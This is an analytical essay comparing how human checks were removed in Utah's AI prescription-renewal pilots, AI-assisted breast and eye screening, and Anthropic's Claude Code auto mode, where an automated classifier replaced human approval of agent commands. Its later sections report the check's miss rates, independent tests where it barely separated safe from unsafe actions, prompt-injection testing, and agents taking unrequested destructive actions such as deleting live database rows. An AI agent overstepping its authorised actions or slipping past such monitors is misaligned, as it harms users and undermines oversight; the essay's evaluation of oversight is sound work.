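The criticism changed the pilot. Outside experts had reviewed the drug list before launch and left flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, on it. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about such drugs, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide in its May memorandum. The office has since removed it, along with butalbital, an ingredient in some headache tablets. This is one reason to publish the list and let people with no part in the project criticise it.

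In the memorandum, the office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and damages were limited to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the limit lifted for renewals under the pilot. It has since reported that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry suitable insurance or insure themselves. Liability terms matter more as physicians stop approving renewals.

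As a compromise, the office proposed that Doctronic recommend that patients either provide their full medical record or have a video visit, and note why any patient declined. The office feared that requiring one of the two would exclude people without a regular doctor. The reasons patients give may be useful to the state, but they don't help a physician who still can't see the record.

### Where the pilot stands, and what the newer ones require

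After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence yet that patients were better off. It later started an independent review of the data Doctronic had supplied.

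The pilot was still in phase one in July 2026. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed it alongside three newer pilots. The pilot's original term ended later that month. According to the office's FAQ, any continuation requires a new decision, and in early December it was unclear whether the office had extended the waiver or let any group of medicines enter phase two. Without an extension, Doctronic would again need a human prescriber for every renewal.

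The newer agreements are stricter as written. Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce says that physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before release, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. That allows at most four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second. Doctronic would have failed the first test with either 91% or 97% agreement.

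Requiring 98% agreement can reward careless reviewing. If two careful physicians disagree 12% of the time, an AI that always made the best decision would still fall well short of 98%. Legion's patients may be easier to agree on, since the pilot sends anyone with suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or severe side effects to a clinician. But if Legion passes, the state should use seeded errors to check that its reviewers weren't simply approving everything, which would produce 100% agreement.

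Nolla Health's AI may diagnose mild acne and choose a cream. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) calls this the first state-regulated path for an AI to issue initial prescriptions. In the first stage, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires two independent physicians to approve each prescription. To advance, the system needs at least 95% agreement across hundreds of cases, and it must never miss a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing, such as pregnancy.

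If the state counts only cases that both physicians approve, the second physician can only lower Nolla's score, the opposite of what happened with Doctronic. Nolla's pilot also requires the company to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then return to reviewing everything. Utah has put some of its strictest rules on one of its safest uses, since the worst likely harm from a wrong acne cream is much milder than from a wrong blood thinner.

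Two more pilots cover prescription renewals by August AI and physiotherapy exercises by Expect Fitness, and there are about 40 further proposals, according to the state's slides. The Utah Department of Commerce has announced that the state is also bringing in outside evaluators. One of the long-term models on the slides would regulate medical AI through clinical trials, which breast screening researchers have begun to run.

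### The Swedish MASAI trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four screening sites randomly assigned about 106,000 women to double reading or to screening with AI.

In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the riskier images. Utah plans to reduce checking as the number of patients grows, whereas the Swedish trial reduced it according to risk, keeping a second reader for the mammograms where a mistake was most likely to matter.

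Lång and colleagues (2023) also set a safety threshold for their analysis of the first 80,000 women. They would have considered the AI arrangement unsafe if it had found 3 or fewer cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, compared with 5.1 under double reading, so the trial continued.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
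| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back for more tests | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Some were in situ cancers, which had not yet grown into the surrounding tissue.

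Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Many are fast-growing cancers or ones the screening missed, and they tend to be more dangerous.

Gommers and colleagues (2026) published those results in January. They had decided beforehand that the AI arrangement would pass if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in the interval cancer rate. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The arrangement therefore passed, but the trial doesn't prove that it reduced interval cancers. If the true effect were an 18% rise, there would be about 3 more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

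Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 might otherwise have appeared at the next screening or later, and early treatment may have helped those women. Others may never have needed treatment. Longer follow-up should help to distinguish these two groups, but it would take many more years to learn whether fewer women die.

The trial tested one AI system in one country with mostly experienced radiologists, and automation bias could be worse among beginners. The AI group had fewer second readings than the control group, and its radiologists also had new information from the AI. The trial therefore supports only the two changes together, and a clinic that used one reader without the AI's marks could not rely on its results.

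### Other screening studies and the remaining reader

Other studies with weaker designs found similar results. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women in Stockholm. One radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, the two radiologists found 250, and the AI alone found 246. But if any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back, so the figure for the AI alone includes a human check on every mammogram the AI flagged.

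In Germany, Eisemann and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. Two radiologists still read each mammogram, so the study gives little direct evidence for removing either one.

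Lauritzen and colleagues (2024) compared screening results before and after the Copenhagen region began using AI to send low-risk mammograms to a single reader. The cancer detection rate rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, while the reading workload fell by about a third. Other changes over those years may explain part of the rise.

Larger randomised trials are on the way. In 2025 the British government announced EDITH, a trial with nearly 700,000 women that will test, among other things, whether one radiologist with AI can replace two. In the American system, only one radiologist reads each mammogram, and removing that person would leave no human reader, so a trial there called PRISM tests whether AI helps the radiologist.

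In the Swedish MASAI trial, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and people decided whom to call back and performed the biopsies. Releasing the least suspicious mammograms without a radiologist reading them would need its own evidence. Suppose a programme did this for 50,000 of 100,000 women, and a radiologist would have found 0.3 cancers per 1,000 in that group. The programme would save at least 50,000 readings and miss 15 cancers. It might find more than 15 extra cancers if radiologists spent the saved time on suspicious images, but only a trial could show whether it did. Even a trial as large as MASAI might be too small to detect a difference of 15 cancers.

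### Where a machine already reads alone

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for a common eye disease caused by diabetes. A nurse or assistant in an ordinary clinic takes the photographs. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year, without a clinician reading the images first.

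Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They decided in advance that, to pass, the software had to detect more than 85% of patients with significant disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%. Specialist graders determined the correct answers, using better images than the software had and without seeing its results. This is much stronger evidence than agreement with a company's own physicians, although the graders could also be wrong.

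The software still missed about 13% of patients with significant disease. This may be acceptable because the disease usually progresses slowly and the patient should return in a year. Many people with diabetes also never have the recommended eye examination, so for them the alternative to the software is no examination. In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, Wolf and colleagues (2024) offered half the AI test during a clinic visit and referred the others to an eye specialist. All of the first group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the second.

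### Agreement or patient outcomes

| Use | Human check removed | Test for removing it | Human check that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctronic renewals | Physician's approval before release | Benchmarks without pass marks, and the state's consent | Review of every renewal afterwards, then 5–10% |
| Legion renewals | Physician's approval before release | More than 98% agreement on 250 requests | Review of the next 1,000, then a monthly sample |
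| Nolla acne prescriptions | Two physicians' approval before release | At least 95% agreement and no missed stop conditions | Weekly reviews afterwards, then at least 10% each month |
| Swedish breast screening | Second radiologist for most mammograms | Interval cancers in a randomised trial | One radiologist for every mammogram |
| Diabetic eye screening | Clinician's reading of the photographs | Preset accuracy against specialist graders | Eye specialist for referred patients |

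Agreement with clinicians is quick to measure, and physicians can check it before a wrong prescription reaches a patient. It is a sensible test for the first weeks of a new system, when the main worry is obvious errors. But measuring agreement means counting the clinician's answer as correct, so an AI that is better than clinicians scores no higher than one that copies their mistakes. If the Swedish researchers had judged the AI arrangement by its agreement with standard double reading, many of the extra cancers it found would have counted as errors.

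Outcomes such as interval cancers avoid this problem, but they take a long time to measure. By the time Gommers and colleagues published, the software they had tested was about five years old. Detecting rare harms also requires very large trials. If one renewal in 1,000 led to serious harm, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Utah's first two phases cover 1,250 patients under the original agreement.

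Some outcomes are common enough for Utah to measure. Suppose 20% of patients run out of medicine when a physician must approve the renewal first, and 15% do when the physician checks it afterwards. About 900 patients in each group would be enough to detect the difference. When a group of medicines is ready for phase two, the state could randomly assign patients to the two arrangements and compare missed doses, emergency visits and blood pressure. Outside physicians could judge a random sample of renewals from both groups without knowing which group each came from. The state could also test the AI on constructed cases with dangerous interactions, which could cover some of the harms too rare for the trial to find.

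Such a trial would suit blood pressure tablets and allergy medicines, where a physician can usually correct a mistake the next day. It should exclude apixaban and the other blood thinners, and a physician should approve each renewal of those drugs in advance, until the software has passed the constructed cases and the state has good results from the safer drugs.

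## Replacing human approval with automated checks in coding tools

Physicians in Utah were still approving every AI prescription renewal six months after Doctronic's service began. Anthropic moved faster with Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an automated check as an alternative to human approval, and from 14 August it made the check the default on most individual and team plans. Anthropic had set the approval requirement itself, so it could drop the requirement without anyone else's agreement.

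### From prompts to an automated check

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked for the user's approval before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer, such as to run a test or delete a folder). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an outside catalogue of AI agents, recorded much the same rule.

Many users avoided the approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

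Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March that users approved 93% of prompts, and by August the rate was 97%. These rates alone don't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle approval prompts. Only 47.7% said they read them carefully, while 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that constant prompts defeated the point of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

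Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, replaces the human reviewer with a second AI model. The agent can read files and edit most project files without a check. For most other actions, the second model reads the user's messages and the proposed command. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. If the second model blocks the command, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task.

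In the March version, a quick first stage decided whether to block each action, and a slower second stage rechecked only the blocked ones. In tests on actions from Anthropic's own staff, the first stage alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of safe ones. Adding the second stage reduced wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised missed dangerous actions to 17%. Anthropic accepted more missed dangerous actions in return for fewer interruptions, although after a wrong block the agent usually only has to try once more. The 17% is based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

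The default has spread since August. It covered every plan from 25 September, according to timwei's blog post *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (2026). In late October, Anthropic began extending it to most of its other apps. Users can switch back to approval prompts, and organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still get them by default.

### The study with 1,053 testers

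Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment from its August announcement. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

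The testers stopped the command 143 times (13.6%). The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

On these figures, requiring a tester as well as the check to approve every command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the check caught but only 5% of those it missed, so they tended to overlook the same dangers as the check.

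People's catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Falling attention is a likely cause, but it may not be the only one, since people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

The August announcement doesn't include the check's false rejection rate. If the rate is the March figure of 0.4%, and 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, the check would stop about nine of them and wrongly block about 40 safe ones. People who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and rejected 3% of all prompts would stop one or two and reject about 300 safe commands. This comparison is rough because it combines data from testers, ordinary users and Anthropic's staff.

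The missing figure also makes customers' reports hard to interpret. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the check works. But at a false rejection rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 safe actions would have about a 10% chance of including a block even if the agent never tried anything dangerous.

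### Would users do better than paid testers?

Anthropic reports that teams using the check finish about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) and that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. Anthropic gains from fewer interruptions, which is a good reason to want an independent repeat of the study. There seems to be none so far.

The choice of testers is a more specific problem. They worked in a test environment, so a bad command could not destroy anything they cared about. A user's main advantage over an automated check is knowing what they meant, and the testers lacked it. A developer who asks an agent to tidy up old files knows which ones matter, but a tester in an unfamiliar project can only guess. However, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

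People refused bad actions much more often in an independent experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user wanted. People who approved each action themselves refused about 60% of those seven, compared with 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. But the task was short and more than a third of the actions were bad, which makes bad actions much easier to notice than in a long coding session.

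A second group in that experiment had an automated reviewer. They still approved 46% of the overreaching actions it sent them for approval. Showing people only the doubtful cases may therefore be less effective than it sounds.

Even a 60% catch rate would be well below the check's 89%. Users probably review commands in their own projects better than the testers did, but they would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers to match the check on commands like these.

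Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, reached a similar view (Willison, 2026). He accepted that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

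Flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, and that all the serious harm was in flagged sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automated ones, the reverse of the ranking among flagged sessions. Anthropic does not report how often it flagged each kind.

Users also chose which mode to work in, and Anthropic had advised them to review high-stakes work themselves, so manual sessions may have included more work that could cause serious harm. In some of those sessions, the user had probably set rules that let commands run without a prompt, so a person may never have seen the harmful command. Differences in session length could bias the comparison the other way, because an agent that works longer without stopping has more chances to do damage.

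Anthropic could settle much of this by randomly assigning a starting mode to new users who agree to take part, then counting serious harms per 1,000 commands across all their sessions.

### Independent tests of the check

In an independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the check on harder cases. They gave the agent 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in running software systems. The tasks made the user's goal clear but not how far the agent could go to reach it. The check missed 81% of the unsafe actions, partly because more than a third of all the actions were edits to project files, which it doesn't examine.

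Its results on the actions it did examine are more worrying. It blocked about 30% of the unsafe actions and 32% of the safe ones, so on these tasks it was no better than chance at telling them apart.

| Who judged | Cases | Bad actions stopped | Safe actions wrongly stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid testers | One clearly dangerous command in a coding session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Participants in a simulation | Seven overreaching actions out of 18 | About 60% | Not reported, but most of the required work got done |
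| Automated check | The testers' dangerous commands | 89% | Not reported |
| Automated check | Actions by Anthropic's staff | 83% | 0.4% |
| Automated check | Ambiguous tasks, counting only the actions it examined | About 30% | 32% |

Ji and colleagues designed their tasks to be difficult and tested an early version, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use today. But they fit Anthropic's own finding that, in most of the misses it examined in March, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. The user is the best person to correct that mistake, so human approval is more useful when the instructions are unclear than for the obvious dangers in Anthropic's experiment.

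A second independent test also found a smaller benefit than Anthropic's results suggest. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 682 tasks in which an agent could easily do harm. The agent did harm in 19.7% of tasks with no approval and in 14.8% with the check. The share of tasks completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 44.0%. In a separate set of safe tasks, the check wrongly blocked 3.9%. The researchers ran the check on an OpenAI model instead of one of Anthropic's, so Anthropic's version might do better or worse.

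The main weakness the researchers found would affect human reviewers too. The text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do, because the same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. The researchers built a system that first runs each command in an isolated environment and shows an AI approver what changed. When this system replaced the built-in check in Claude Code, the share of tasks that resulted in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. A list of changed files might help a person as much as it helped the AI, but the study didn't test this.

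Neither test included human reviewers, so they can't show whether people would have done better on the same cases.

Anthropic also paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a file or web page try to redirect the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded with the check on. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the check, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models. The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If repeats of a scenario tend to have the same result, the true success rate with the check on could be as high as about 4%.

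In the same evaluation, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against an OpenAI model running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with its own automatic reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published, so that figure may be out of date.

### Decisions that people still make

Users take some larger decisions more seriously than single commands. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. A rejected plan isn't necessarily a caught error, because users also reject plans they want to change, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. But these users have evidently read at least part of the plan.

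| Decision | Original default | Default now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Editing a file in the project | User approves | No approval; the user can inspect the change afterwards |
| Running a command that could change something | User approves | Automated check |
| Continuing after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | Did not arise | User decides, if one is present |
| Carrying out a plan, if the user asked for one | User approves | User approves, and can let the agent carry it out without further prompts |
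| Merging a pull request into the shared code | User approves the command | The check blocks it if no person has approved the pull request |
| Changing a live production system | User approves the command | The check blocks it unless the user clearly authorised it; Anthropic advises personal review |

Coding tools no longer require human approval of each action by default, and only part of that approval has moved to larger decisions, since planning is optional. In unattended runs, there may be nobody to take over after repeated blocks, so the agent skips the blocked action and continues with the rest.

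Approval of finished code also depends on how a team works. In March, the check's default rules blocked an agent from sending changes directly to a project's main version. According to the current documentation, the rules now allow this unless the project has its own protection or the change breaks another rule. If a developer works alone, an agent could therefore change the main version without anyone approving the code. By contrast, Salerno and colleagues note that GitHub's coding agent can send changes only to a separate copy, so another step is needed before the changes reach the main version.

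Anthropic's standard for replacing approval prompts with an automated check was that the check be at least as safe as an average user clicking through the prompts. That standard is fair for routine work if the average user would otherwise click without reading, but it is too low for someone who reviews every command carefully. In March, Anthropic wrote that the check is "arguably a regression" for such a person. In August it still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

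Some customers still review certain work themselves. At Gusto, the engineer Chad Kunsman checks each action by hand when working on production infrastructure. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, Kai Zhou uses the automated check for all coding but reviews what Claude writes about colleagues' pull requests before it goes out. These customers may not be typical, because Vorwerck chose ones who liked the product.

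Returning to human approval is unusually easy. If Anthropic turns off the automated check on its servers, new sessions start with the old approval prompts. Unlike an insurer's former clerks, users could resume approving commands immediately, but they would probably review them no better than before.

### Human sign-off on AI-written code

Many teams that let agents run commands freely still want a person to approve the finished code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 50% said they required additional human review for high-risk changes, and only 7% said they reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-written code roughly the same way as other pull requests. The researchers recruited through social media and a paid survey site, so the sample doesn't represent all developers.

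Reviewing finished code is also difficult. In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues confidently missed hidden defects, which supports the second complaint.

More output also leaves less time for each review. If a team produces 25% more pull requests and its reviewers work the same hours, the time per pull request falls by 20%. Reviewers may already be spending less effort on AI-written code. Salerno and colleagues cite research by Gao and others that found teams merged pull requests co-written by AI faster, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews, than those written only by people.

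Finished code also doesn't show everything the agent did. An agent could delete a database or expose a password along the way and still produce a flawless pull request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and need to supervise the work as it happens. But in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people who read a detailed record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

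A team also can't assume that careful code reviewers are careful about commands. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate was 70% among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents and 43% among those who didn't, so warnings alone may not help.

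A team that wants sign-off to catch errors should require it for fewer changes and allow more time for each. Suppose agents produce 100 pull requests a week and 10 of them affect payments or customer data. Ten hours of review would allow six minutes for each of the 100, or an hour for each of the 10. The team could plant known errors in both groups for a month to see whether the longer reviews catch more. It would still need automated tests and a way to undo changes for the other 90. It should also restrict what the agent can access, because the commands an agent runs while writing code can do damage before anyone reviews the code.
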